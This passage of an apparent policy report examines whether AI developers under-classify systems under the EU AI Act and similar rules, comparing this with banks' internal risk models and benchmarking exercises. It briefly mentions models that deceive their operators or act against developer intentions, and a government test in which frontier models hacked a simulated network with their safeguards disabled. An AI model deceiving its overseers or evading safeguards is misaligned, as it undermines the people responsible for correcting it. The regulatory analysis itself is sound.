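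Under the Code, the company would have to record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The required forecasts also help, because a change in May would look suspicious if the company had predicted in January that its models would reach the upper level by autumn. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed combining their forecasts into an industry-wide estimate, which would make it harder for one company to claim that the threshold was still far away.

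California requires a company to publish a material change and its justification within 30 days. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. The May revision would probably satisfy both rules.

### What each method can and cannot catch

A compute count is hard to falsify. Training at this scale leaves records of chips, electricity and payments, some of them held by suppliers the developer does not control. In the worked example, the disputed items make up about a fifth of the total. Companies can still change the count lawfully, but they usually have to change what they do, for example by publishing data or training a smaller model.

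The European Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Its guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to identify general-purpose models, and they give the example of a speech transcription model that exceeds it but is too narrow to qualify. Compute can also understate risk at the upper threshold, where a distilled model may be more dangerous than a less efficient one trained with three times the compute.

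A capability level is closer to what the law is meant to regulate. It would cover the distilled model, and it can rise when a developer adds tools to a model without further training. But two careful companies could give the same model different levels, and an outsider would need access to the model and a good deal of time to tell which was right.

The compute count resembles the standardised approach in banking, because the regulator applies a fixed threshold to a quantity that the firm reports. The capability level gives developers more freedom than internal models give banks, because the developer also writes the rule that turns its score into a level, whereas banks have to use the Basel Committee's formula.

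Caputo and colleagues want to narrow that freedom by standardising the tiers and, where possible, defining them by the probability and severity of harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. This would make companies' ratings easier to compare, but the estimates would be even harder for supervisors to check than those for bank loans, since a catastrophe caused by AI might happen only once or never. For risks where numerical estimates would be too uncertain to use, Caputo and colleagues recommend scenarios instead.

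Combining the two methods also leaves a gap below the compute threshold. In the EU, the number of training operations determines which developers have to test for systemic risk, so the maker of a distilled model at 9.4 × 10^24 operations has no duty to run the tests that might show the model belongs in the upper tier. The Commission could run public benchmarks on the model after its release and designate it, but the model would already be on the market, and if its developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies.

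## Whether AI developers' classifications will drift downward

A provider can gain by placing a high-risk system in the lower tier. How much depends on what the lower tier saves, how likely an authority is to notice and what the provider then has to pay. If S is the saving, p the chance of detection and F the fine, a provider that cares only about money gains when

S > p × F

The break-even chance of detection is S / F, the saving from the lower tier divided by the fine. Suppose the lower tier saves €40,000 per system and the fine is €15 million, the highest the AI Act allows for this kind of breach by most large companies. The break-even chance is then 0.27%, so catching one wrongly exempted system in 375 would remove the profit. But for a firm with an annual turnover of €2 million, the highest fine is €60,000, and the authority would have to catch two in three.

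### What the lower tier saves

The saving is the least certain of the three numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the Digital Omnibus, repeats a 2021 estimate that a provider already following standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The document says there are "no reliable calculations" because most of the Act does not apply yet. It also estimates that costs would rise by about a third if technical standards were missing.

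Industry figures are much higher. *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that setting up a quality management system, which the Act requires of high-risk providers, costs hundreds of thousands of euros. The Commission left this cost out, reasoning that most AI companies already have such a system. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association study that estimates €300,000 a year for operating the system and more than €200,000 for certification. The certification figure does not apply to a CV tool, because biometric systems are currently the only listed uses that can need an outside body's approval. Yew and colleagues cite a total of up to €400,000 for some systems.

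CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that critics had applied such costs to all AI investment when only about 10% of systems would bear them. The objection is fair as to the cost to the economy, but it does not change what a provider would pay if its own product were classified as high-risk.

The €40,000 figure is therefore an assumption that falls between the two camps. It is too high for a medical software company with a quality system and probably too low for a start-up that has to build one. Avoiding the high-risk label may also preserve sales, because employers that use a high-risk system take on duties of their own, such as assigning trained staff to oversee it, and may prefer a product without the label.

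### The highest fine and the likely fine

The European Commission's *Article 80*, an online edition of the rule on wrongly exempted systems, refers to fines "in accordance with Article 99" without naming a paragraph. Paragraph 4 of the EU AI Act's *Article 99* fits best, because it covers breaches of a high-risk provider's obligations, which a provider that wrongly exempts its system will normally have skipped. It caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the cap is the lower of the two, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, the next size up. The larger cap of €35 million or 7% applies only to banned practices.

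The table gives the break-even chance of detection for several savings, assuming that the authority imposes the highest fine.

| Provider's turnover | Highest fine | Saving of €15,000 | Saving of €40,000 | Saving of €400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million (small firm) | €60,000 | 25% | 67% | Always pays |
| €10 million (small firm) | €300,000 | 5% | 13% | Always pays |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 0.5% | 1.3% | 13% |
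| €400 million (large company) | €15 million | 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.7% |

The simple formula overstates the incentive to under-classify, because a provider that gets caught must bring its system into compliance and so loses the saving. Under-classification pays only if p is below S / (S + F). For the smallest firm in the table, with a saving of €40,000, the break-even chance of being caught falls from 67% to 40%, while for the large company it hardly changes.

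More seriously, actual fines may be far below the cap. Authorities must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the provider's size and cooperation, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. National rules must also consider smaller firms' economic viability. If the large company expected a fine of €200,000 rather than €15 million, its break-even chance would rise from 0.27% to about 17%.

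A provider that misclassified its system in good faith may owe no fine. Article 80 provides for a fine only if the provider misses the deadline for correcting the problem or misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. An authority could argue that the provider also breached its ordinary duties in the meantime, but the article seems to mean that a prompt correction normally ends the matter. Without a fine, an optimistic provider that gets caught bears the same compliance costs it would have had anyway, only later. However, it must also correct every affected system it has sold in the EU, and rebuilding a product already in use can cost more than building it properly at the start.

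Deliberate misreporting is riskier because supplying misleading information to an authority that asks for it carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again with the lower figure for smaller firms. The penalties therefore discourage lying more than wishful thinking, although a rejected job applicant is affected the same way in either case.

### The chance of detection

An authority may evaluate an exempted system only if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, and the EU database of registered systems is an obvious place to look. The European Commission estimated that at most 1,485 companies would need to register exempted systems there. It started with 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed that a third also develop it and that a tenth of those have potentially high-risk applications, which left 7,425. It then assumed that at most 20% of these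 would qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption.

The estimate averages 55 companies per member state. One official spending a week on each could review them all in about a year, so detection rates far above 0.27% are feasible for registered systems. But the estimate excludes companies with fewer than ten employees, and a provider that decides its product has no listed use does not register it. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing authorities, and some reported that they were competing with private employers for scarce AI experts.

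Telecoms associations welcomed the Commission's plan to drop registration for exempted systems, while consumer groups and the EU's data protection bodies opposed it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026). The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, argued that a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk should not stay inside the company. The Commission expected dropping the requirement to save €100 per company, or at most €148,500 a year across the EU. Lawmakers were right to keep the requirement, because even a modest improvement in detecting misclassified systems would be worth more than those savings.

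### What a model of strategic reporting predicts

The break-even calculation takes the saving and the fine as given. Colliard asks how a regulator should set them when a bank knows its own risk and the regulator does not. In his model, banks choose optimistic risk models when capital requirements respond too strongly to reported risk relative to the cost of misreporting. If the regulator cannot penalise banks afterwards, the best rule makes requirements less sensitive to the report. Banks that report low risk then hold more capital than their reports would justify, and they gain less by understating their risk.

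Under the AI Act, a developer's obligations rise with its reported classification in a single large step, from a written assessment and a short form to the full set of requirements. Colliard's reasoning suggests narrowing this gap by adding to the lighter obligations or reducing the heavier ones. The Digital Omnibus narrowed it somewhat by letting all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest. It also lowered the highest fine for small mid-caps, which works in the opposite direction.

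The model also yields a way to distinguish strategic choices from honest mistakes. If banks are acting strategically, more of them should choose optimistic models when demand for loans rises, when capital requirements tighten or when those requirements become more sensitive to reported risk. None of these changes should affect honest mistakes. The same test applies to AI, except that strong demand should weaken a provider's motive to under-classify. A bank needs capital for every extra loan, so strong demand makes its capital requirement more burdensome, whereas a software provider pays roughly the same compliance cost whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. The products most likely to be under-classified should therefore be those with high compliance costs and little revenue.

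Colliard's strongest remedy is to penalise a bank whose losses are unlikely under its own model. This has no direct equivalent for AI tiers, because a provider that classifies its CV tool as exempt makes no numerical prediction that later events could contradict.

### How banks and AI developers differ

Banks estimate risk on a continuous scale, and every small cut in a reported probability of default (PD) saves a little capital. An AI provider gains nothing from making a clearly high-risk system look slightly less risky, because the system stays in the same tier. Under-classification should therefore be rare among products far from the boundary and common near it, where a small change in wording can remove almost all of the regulatory burden. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts post-2008 bank rules to AI companies' internal use of their most advanced models, and argues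 for gradual requirements partly because hard cut-offs invite gaming.

Gradual requirements can also be gamed. Mehta proposes a risk measure that multiplies a model's effective training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach. A developer that understated both scores by 10% would lower the result by 19% without crossing any line that an auditor would notice. Banks' internal models have the same weakness. A fixed threshold is easier to game, but only for the few products close to it, so it probably produces less under-classification overall.

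AI providers are more likely to under-classify their systems because they don't need prior approval. German supervisors approved banks' models portfolio by portfolio, yet the banks' estimates of default probability were still too low. AI providers are unlikely to do better just because they need no approval. They can, however, correct a mistaken classification immediately, without applying for permission.

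Outsiders have a harder time checking risk classifications against outcomes in AI than in banking. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could compare banks' predictions with thousands of recorded defaults. A hiring tool may harm good applicants who never get an interview and never learn why. Even if one of them sued and won, the case would establish that the tool discriminated, not that it belonged in the upper tier.

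On the other hand, an authority can check a tier without the long wait for outcomes that a bank supervisor faces. An inspector can find out whether a product ranks applicants by reading the documentation and trying the software, without needing to know how many applicants it will harm. Lasting under-classification is therefore less likely than in banking for products with a clear function, provided that someone checks them. Two inspectors might disagree about software whose function falls between filing documents and selecting evidence.

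A bank that understates its risk saves capital on every loan for as long as the loan lasts, and the saving matters most when its capital is thin. Compliance with the AI Act, by contrast, is mainly a cost of launching and maintaining a product. A €40,000 compliance cost spread over 1,000 customers is €40 each, which is hardly worth risking the company's reputation to avoid. For a start-up with five customers and a few months of cash, the same cost could decide whether the product launches. Such start-ups are the nearest equivalent to weakly capitalised banks, and they face the lowest fines under the Act.

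A bank with many loans has thousands of chances to understate its risk, and it makes new estimates every year. An AI provider seldom reassesses a product, so drift in AI classifications would come mainly from new products and versions. Providers could also imitate each other. If one claims an exemption and no authority objects, its competitors can read the entry in the public register and conclude that their similar products qualify too. A company that kept the high-risk label would then be at a disadvantage, because its product would place burdens on customers that rival products did not.

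Downward drift will probably be more limited among AI developers than the banking record might suggest. Small providers with products close to the boundary are likely to under-classify them, and others could copy them if authorities do not challenge the early cases. Widespread under-classification of plainly high-risk systems is much less likely, because it is easy to see and large companies face fines far above what they would save.

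### Why some firms will classify too high

By the same calculation, a large company has a reason to be overly cautious. If its lawyers see a 5% chance that an authority would overturn an exemption and impose a fine of €1 million, the expected cost is €50,000, more than the assumed saving. Lawyers and compliance officers also get blamed for a fine, but seldom for unnecessary paperwork. A company that sells to hospitals or banks may find that its customers demand high-risk documentation whatever the law requires, because they want protection if something goes wrong.

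Vague rules strengthen this tendency in firms that fear the regulator. In the European Commission's consultation, 52 companies that develop AI named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as an obstacle, second only to missing standards and guidance. About 30% of the small firms in a separate panel reported the same difficulty. The Act's duty to ensure that staff understand AI is an early example of how firms respond when they cannot tell how much compliance is enough. In a survey of companies that had pledged to comply early, 54% said they had incurred extra costs because the requirement was unclear, although they were already training their staff. Only 44 companies responded, and firms that volunteer to comply early are presumably more cautious than most.

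However, a cautious provider can test its CV tool for bias, document it thoroughly and give customers everything they ask for while still declaring the tool exempt. That would protect it against a lawsuit and satisfy a worried buyer without exposing it to the legal duties of a high-risk provider. Liability and customer pressure therefore give more reason to expect careful products than high classifications. Fear of fines does affect the classification itself, but mostly at companies large enough to face big fines.

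Buyers can also push classifications downward. An employer that wants to avoid the duties of a high-risk user might ask the vendor to confirm in writing that the tool is exempt, and a vendor that classifies cautiously could lose the sale.

### What firms and governments have declared so far

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the European evidence consists of what firms expected. The German initiative appliedAI and several national AI associations surveyed 113 start-ups for their *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). A third thought that their systems would be high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% of all AI applications. This is weak evidence that firms will classify their systems too high, because the start-ups answered while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, when it suited them to show how heavy the burden would be, and before the exemption had its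 final form. Firms may also classify their systems differently once a high-risk label brings compliance costs.

In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI examined 106 uses of AI in companies. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not settle the remaining 40%. These unclear cases matter most for drift, because providers could classify them either way without misstating a fact. If providers resolved them all in their own favour, the high-risk share would be 18%, and if they resolved them all cautiously, it would be 58%. The final guidelines should reduce the unclear share, though perhaps not by as much as the Commission hopes.

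The best evidence from a law already in force comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion have had to commission a bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's score is the only criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule people's conclusions. The employer judges whether its tool meets this test.

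For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers concluded that the law gives employers so much discretion over whether they are covered that the absence of a report proves nothing. The result is consistent with heavy under-classification but does not measure how common it is.

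A later audit suggests that some of the missing reports were violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, but candidates who receive no notice are unlikely to complain. The penalties are also small, starting at $500, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a borderline tool therefore risked little by deciding that the law did not apply.

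Government departments have no profit motive to underrate their AI systems, but their records raise a similar question about which systems get assessed. Most of the Algorithmic Impact Assessments that Canadian federal departments have published place the system in the lower two of four levels. The immigration department rated its system for sorting visitor visa applications at level II. This moderate rating is defensible because the system can approve the eligibility of routine applicants but cannot refuse anyone. Departments have published only a few dozen assessments, while the government's register of AI systems, launched in November 2025, lists more than 400. Many of those systems need no assessment because they do not help to make decisions about people, but each department decides whether its own systems are exempt.

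American agencies' inventories for 2024 listed about 2,100 uses of AI outside defence and intelligence, and the agencies classed about 350 of them, or one in six, as affecting people's rights or safety. This share is slightly above the Commission's range for Europe, as expected for agencies that decide on benefits, policing and medical care. Nobody has published an independent classification of the same uses, so the figure cannot show whether agencies were too lenient.

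The American series is also hard to compare over time. The White House memorandum of April 2025 replaced the separate categories for rights and safety with a single high-impact category, so a change in the share after 2024 could reflect the new definition. The later inventories let an agency record that a use was presumed to be high-impact but that the agency concluded otherwise. This option is worth copying because it separates rebutted presumptions from uses that were never presumed to be high-impact.

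These records share a weakness. In New York, Canada and the EU, a firm or department first decides whether the rule applies to its system at all, and a decision that it doesn't usually leaves no public trace. Counts of declared tiers therefore leave out the systems that firms and departments decided were not covered.

### Frontier developers have moved in both directions

Developers of the most advanced models publish more about their own ratings, and the record is mixed. Some revisions have loosened what a developer's safety framework requires. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of risk that its framework tracks and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered certain employees with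 privileged access to the model's weights. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

Anthropic was also cautious in the same release. It applied the stricter level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence. Both developers wanted proof for the lower rating rather than the higher one, which is more than the law required.

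A high rating does not settle what a developer has to do, as an alleged breach in February 2026 shows. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied a breach, saying that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI itself had written. A developer that reads its duties narrowly has less reason to underrate its models' risk.

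By late 2026, OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical. The UK AI Security Institute supported this rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, OpenAI's rating is clear evidence against the view that developers always rate their models too low.

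Commercial motives help explain the difference from banks. A developer can use a Critical cybersecurity rating to show buyers, investors and governments that its model is extremely capable, whereas no bank attracts customers by announcing that its borrowers are likely to default. Outsiders can also test a released model within weeks, so a developer that gave an obvious skill a low rating would soon be embarrassed. But a developer gains no prestige from reporting that its model deceives its operators or that its safeguards fail, and outsiders find these problems much harder to test for. Developers are therefore more likely to be optimistic when rating these risks than when rating what a model can do.

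The evidence on frontier developers does little to support a simple downward drift in capability ratings. It better supports a gradual loosening of the duties attached to each rating, which counting the ratings would not detect. The sample is tiny, though, and the companies that publish detailed frameworks may be the ones with the least to hide.

### What drift would look like in the EU register

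Providers will start to fill the EU register in earnest once the rules for listed uses apply in December 2027, so the first useful trend will probably appear around 2030. The first figure to track is the share of registered systems with listed uses that providers declare exempt. The European Commission assumed this share would be at most 20%, but that was a guess for a cost calculation, so a first-year figure of 30% would not prove gaming. Changes in the share among newly launched products matter more, along with whether the products themselves have changed.

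Suppose that providers register 1,000 systems with listed uses in both 2028 and 2031, and exempt 200 of them in 2028 and 350 in 2031. The increase alone would not show downward drift, because vendors may have redesigned their products to stay out of the upper tier. Authorities could check by examining a random sample of 100 exempted systems from each year. If they overturn 10 exemptions in the first sample and 30 in the second, about 20 systems were wrongly exempt in 2028 and 105 in 2031. The share of truly high-risk systems that providers had placed in the lower tier would have risen from 2.4% to about 14%, which is downward drift. If authorities overturned only five in the second sample, the share would be 2.6%, and the increase in exemptions would reflect a change in the products.

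The sample has to be random. If authorities examine only suspicious entries, the share they overturn will depend on how well they choose which entries to examine, and it could rise simply because they get better at choosing.

Several patterns would suggest that firms are choosing lower tiers strategically rather than making honest mistakes. Under Colliard's test, exemptions should be more common where the saving is larger, for instance among firms without an existing quality management system. Wrong exemptions should also be concentrated among firms whose maximum fine is low. It would be suspicious if a provider registered a product as high-risk, then re-registered it as exempt after changing only its description. Honest errors would produce some corrections that raise the tier, so a register in which almost every correction lowers it would also point to strategy.

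To find products that providers never registered, authorities would have to list the products that vendors advertise for recruitment, credit or education and check which are missing from the register. If the number of advertised products grew while registrations did not, classifications would be drifting downward among unregistered products, as may already have happened in New York.

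## Testing many assessors on the same benchmark portfolio

The EU register will show how many systems their providers exempt, but authorities will have to inspect products one by one to learn whether the exemptions are correct. Bank supervisors can compare firms' judgment with less work. They send every bank the same list of borrowers or trading positions, collect the banks' risk estimates, find the median for each case and question any bank whose answers are far from it.

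Suppose one bank's loans have an average risk weight of 30% and another's 50%. The first bank may have safer borrowers, or it may judge similar borrowers more generously. If both banks assess the same 100 companies and the first bank's risk weights are still 40% lower, its choice of borrowers cannot explain the gap. If the two sets of weights match, the original gap probably comes from differences between their borrowers.

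Supervisors can test trading models on fictional positions, because a model can value any position it is given. But a bank needs to know something about a company to estimate its probability of default (PD), so credit exercises tend to use real companies that several banks already lend to, as the American study of syndicated loans did.

### What the Basel Committee found in 2013

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared the credit risk estimates of 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions for the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. The banks reported the PD and loss given default (LGD) they had assigned to these borrowers. The Committee converted each bank's estimates into a risk weight and compared it with the median for that borrower, using only borrowers that at least four banks had assessed.

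The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. They differed most on LGD. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks used one fixed LGD for most of the list, and that figure differed from bank to bank. Some also gave lower PDs to borrowers from their own region, which could reflect either favouritism or better information.

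To show how these differences affected capital ratios, the Committee assumed every bank had a ratio of 10% and recalculated it with the median risk weights. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which €40 billion comes from loans to governments, banks and companies. If its risk weights for those loans are 20% below the median, the €40 billion becomes €50 billion at median weights. Total risk-weighted assets rise to €110 billion and the capital ratio falls to 9.1%.

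On this calculation, 22 of the 32 banks would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%. The most optimistic bank would have dropped by 2.2 points and the most cautious would have gained 1.8. Only two banks would have lost more than one point, so the exercise does not suggest that most large banks differed greatly from each other. The figures are rough, because the companies on the list made up less than a tenth of the average bank's company lending. They were also mostly large, well-known companies, which seldom default, so banks had little data on them.

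The Basel Committee visited 12 of the banks to ask about the differences. Some outliers had applied data on medium-sized firms to large, safe ones. Others had adjusted their LGDs by expert judgment because they had too few defaults to study. The Committee stressed that an outlier is not necessarily wrong and that nobody knows the true level of risk.

The December report on trading risk in the same series, also called *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), covered 17 banks and 42 test portfolios, some simple and some complex. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the banks' capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the mean. The Committee then recalculated value at risk using the same data length, scaling method and percentile method for every bank, which removed about a third of the spread. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses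 that the banks calculated for the portfolios from past market movements.

Banks also disagreed about how much gains on one position would offset losses on another. For the portfolio that combined all the ordinary test positions, one bank's model put the total risk 60% below the sum of the separate risks, and another's put it 87% below. If the separate risks added up to €100 million, the first bank would report €40 million and the second €13 million.

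### The yearly European exercise

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for the EU's banks, repeats the comparison every year. EU law requires national supervisors to assess the quality of banks' methods annually, and the EBA's *Final Report on ITS (EU) 2016/2070* (2025) describes how the EBA calculates benchmark values and sends them to supervisors for these assessments. A supervisor can then ask an outlying bank to explain the difference, and either accept the explanation or investigate further.

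The EBA (2026) published the latest results in June, covering 43 banks with internal models for trading risk. The spread in value at risk remained historically low, though banks differed more on risk in stressed markets. Supervisors had few concerns and judged most deviations justified. This could mean that the models are sound or that supervisors are easy to persuade, and the number of accepted explanations doesn't show which.

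Banks that applied the regulators' standardised method to the test positions also got different results. In the main part of the calculation the average spread was 8%, and the EBA flagged seven banks for further review. Some of the differences came from how banks converted currencies and assigned shares to industries. AI providers answering a fixed questionnaire would presumably differ too, even if none of them tried to game it.

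According to the EBA (2026) report on credit risk, banks' estimates of the probability of default have moved closer together since 2015 in several types of lending, while their estimates of loss given default show no clear trend. The narrower spread could mean that banks have become more accurate, but their estimates would also converge if they had all become too optimistic.

The EBA therefore also compares PDs with actual default rates. Defaults on most types of household and small-business lending have risen since 2022, and in some cases the banks' average PD has risen less. The EBA sees this as a sign that banks may have become less cautious in their estimates, especially for portfolios sensitive to the economy. It does not treat the comparison as a proper test of the estimates, because a PD is a long-run average and should lag behind a sudden rise in defaults.

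The EBA has also begun to compare the PDs that banks use for capital with those they use in their accounts to set aside money for bad loans. For company loans under the advanced approach, the median bank's accounting PD was 81% of its regulatory PD. In most types of lending, about a quarter of banks had a higher PD in their accounts. If banks understated only their regulatory PDs, accounting PDs should be higher more often. But regulatory PDs include safety margins and minimum values, and banks also have a motive to keep accounting PDs low, since higher ones reduce profit. The comparison is most useful for identifying individual banks whose two PDs are hard to reconcile.

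### A bias that every firm shares

Suppose an authority asks five developers to classify 20 fictional AI systems as high-risk or not. The authority has no answer key, so it compares each developer's answers with the majority answer for each system. The majority answer is high-risk for six systems.

| Developer | Systems declared high-risk | Answers that differ from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 |
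| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 4 |

Developer E stands out, and the authority would ask it to explain why it exempts systems that the other four consider high-risk. Developer C looks perfect. Suppose experts then write an answer key that classifies ten of the 20 systems as high-risk.

| Developer | High-risk systems it missed | Other systems it wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
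| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 0 |

All five developers classified too low. Together they made 21 errors that would save them money and one that would cost them money, which is hard to explain by honest confusion alone. Developer C always agreed with the majority but missed more high-risk systems than any other developer except E. Developer B departed from the majority more often than A or D but missed no more high-risk systems than either.

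Bank supervisors eventually get a kind of key, because borrowers default or do not. For AI tiers, someone has to write one.

Even without an answer key, repeating the exercise can reveal drift in how firms classify systems. If the five developers together declare 30 systems high-risk in one year and 22 in a later one, safer products cannot explain the fall, because the cases are the same. The Basel Committee re-ran some of its first trading portfolios in its second exercise for a similar purpose. A change in the law or the guidelines could still explain a fall, and firms might remember their earlier answers. To make repeated cases harder to recognise, the authority could mix a few of them with new ones and change the names and details.

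### How firms respond to the test

Once firms know the median, it can influence their estimates. A bank whose PDs are well above its peers' can cite the benchmark when asking its supervisor for permission to lower them, but a bank with low PDs will not volunteer to raise its own. Supervisors can push low banks to raise their PDs, but if they push less hard than high banks push to lower theirs, the median will fall a little with each round. When the Basel Committee considered publishing reference values for banks' estimates, it warned that they must not become safe harbours and that narrowing the spread should not lower risk-weighted assets overall.

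In banking, convergence can also be dangerous, because banks that use similar models may all sell the same assets at once in a crisis. The Committee therefore considers some diversity desirable. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* argues that regulators undermine this benefit when they harmonise banks' assessments. This argument carries little weight for legal tiers, because if two companies sell the same CV-ranking tool, the public gains nothing from one of them calling it exempt.

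Firms may also take more care with test cases than with their ordinary work. A company could have its best lawyer classify the 20 fictional systems strictly and keep classifying its own products leniently, since the test doesn't affect what it sells. The 2013 credit exercise reduced this problem by concentrating on borrowers to which the banks had lent. That approach is harder to copy for AI because two providers seldom classify the same product, but an authority could include a lightly disguised description of a firm's own product among the test cases. A provider that called the disguised version high-risk but had registered the original as exempt would have to explain the difference.

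### Experiments with people and language models

The largest study of practitioners using the AI Act's categories cannot be used to calculate error rates, because participants each classified one AI system of their own choosing, with no common set of cases and no answer key. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) tested an online questionnaire they had built to lead users through the Act's definitions, banned practices, high-risk rules and transparency duties. Of the 78 participants, all employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff, 11 used the questionnaire while researchers watched and 67 used it alone. The researchers do not report whether errors leaned high or low.

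The researchers saw participants make mistakes. When asked about banned practices, some considered how others might misuse the system rather than its intended use, which would tend to push the system into a higher tier. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which has different meanings in different EU laws. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them named the one on whether other EU laws require an outside check of the product. Of ten participants whom the researchers had watched, only half felt confident using the tool without help. Participants relied most on definitions and worked examples, and the researchers recommend an official catalogue of classified systems.

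Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, came closer to a benchmarking exercise. They asked 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, to classify eight real AI systems under the 2021 draft of the Act, which had four tiers. Each person classified four systems after reading the relevant articles and the other four using a decision tree of up to 12 questions.

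The researchers scored only the four systems that the draft law itself discussed, because the correct answers for the others were open to dispute. Participants classified these four correctly 66% of the time unaided and 72% with the tree, a difference of two correct answers out of 32, which could easily be luck. People with legal training did only slightly better, at 71% unaided. Participants had nothing to gain from either answer, yet they got about a third of these easy cases wrong, which suggests that honest mistakes will be common.

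Hanif and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. With the decision tree, alpha rose from 0.32 to 0.44 for the four clear systems but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for the four difficult ones. A more structured procedure may therefore do little to improve agreement on borderline products, where under-classification is most likely.

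The errors went in both directions, though the researchers did not count them. Nearly half of those who used the tree on a system that recognises patients' emotions put it in the tier with only transparency duties, although it was high-risk in the answer key. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

A language model can also serve as an assessor. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four tiers, following rules that people had derived from the Act. They then gave a smaller model from Mistral the relevant articles and asked it to classify the descriptions. It identified 88% of the high-risk systems but only 29% of the 99 minimal-risk ones, rating the other 70 too high.

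Most of those errors probably did not cross the boundary that matters for compliance costs. The Mistral model labelled about 93 systems high-risk, compared with 86 in the key, and overused the tier for transparency duties much more. The result is weak evidence about classification in general, because another language model wrote both the cases and the key, and some cases are doubtful. One case, labelled high-risk in the key, describes software that manipulates social media content to sway voters, which might be banned. Stronger models would also probably make fewer mistakes.

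These experiments measure confusion rather than gaming, because no company saved money by choosing a lower tier, so they are a useful baseline. If disinterested people and models err in both directions on a set of descriptions, but providers err mostly downward on the same set, the providers' incentives probably explain the difference.

### A benchmark for use-based tiers

An authority could send providers a set of one-page system descriptions and ask for each system's tier, any exemption condition that applies and a sentence of reasoning. Each description would need to cover the system's purpose, data and output, and what people do with that output. Participants in Hanif and colleagues' study complained that they had to make assumptions without such details.

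The test would reveal far more if some descriptions formed a series instead of each being a single yes-or-no case. For example, ten versions of a CV tool could run from plain filing through keyword search and sorting by relevance to full ranking. The authority would record the version at which each provider switches from exempt to high-risk. If most switch at the fifth version and one switches at the ninth, the authority learns how generous that provider is, much as a probability of default (PD) estimate shows how optimistic a bank is.

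The European Commission is the obvious choice to write the answer key. It has already published worked examples in its draft guidelines, and the AI Act Service Desk's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* offers a short checklist. However, providers can copy published examples, so the test would need new ones. If the Commission alone wrote the key, the test would also measure how far providers depart from the Commission's reading, which does not bind the courts.

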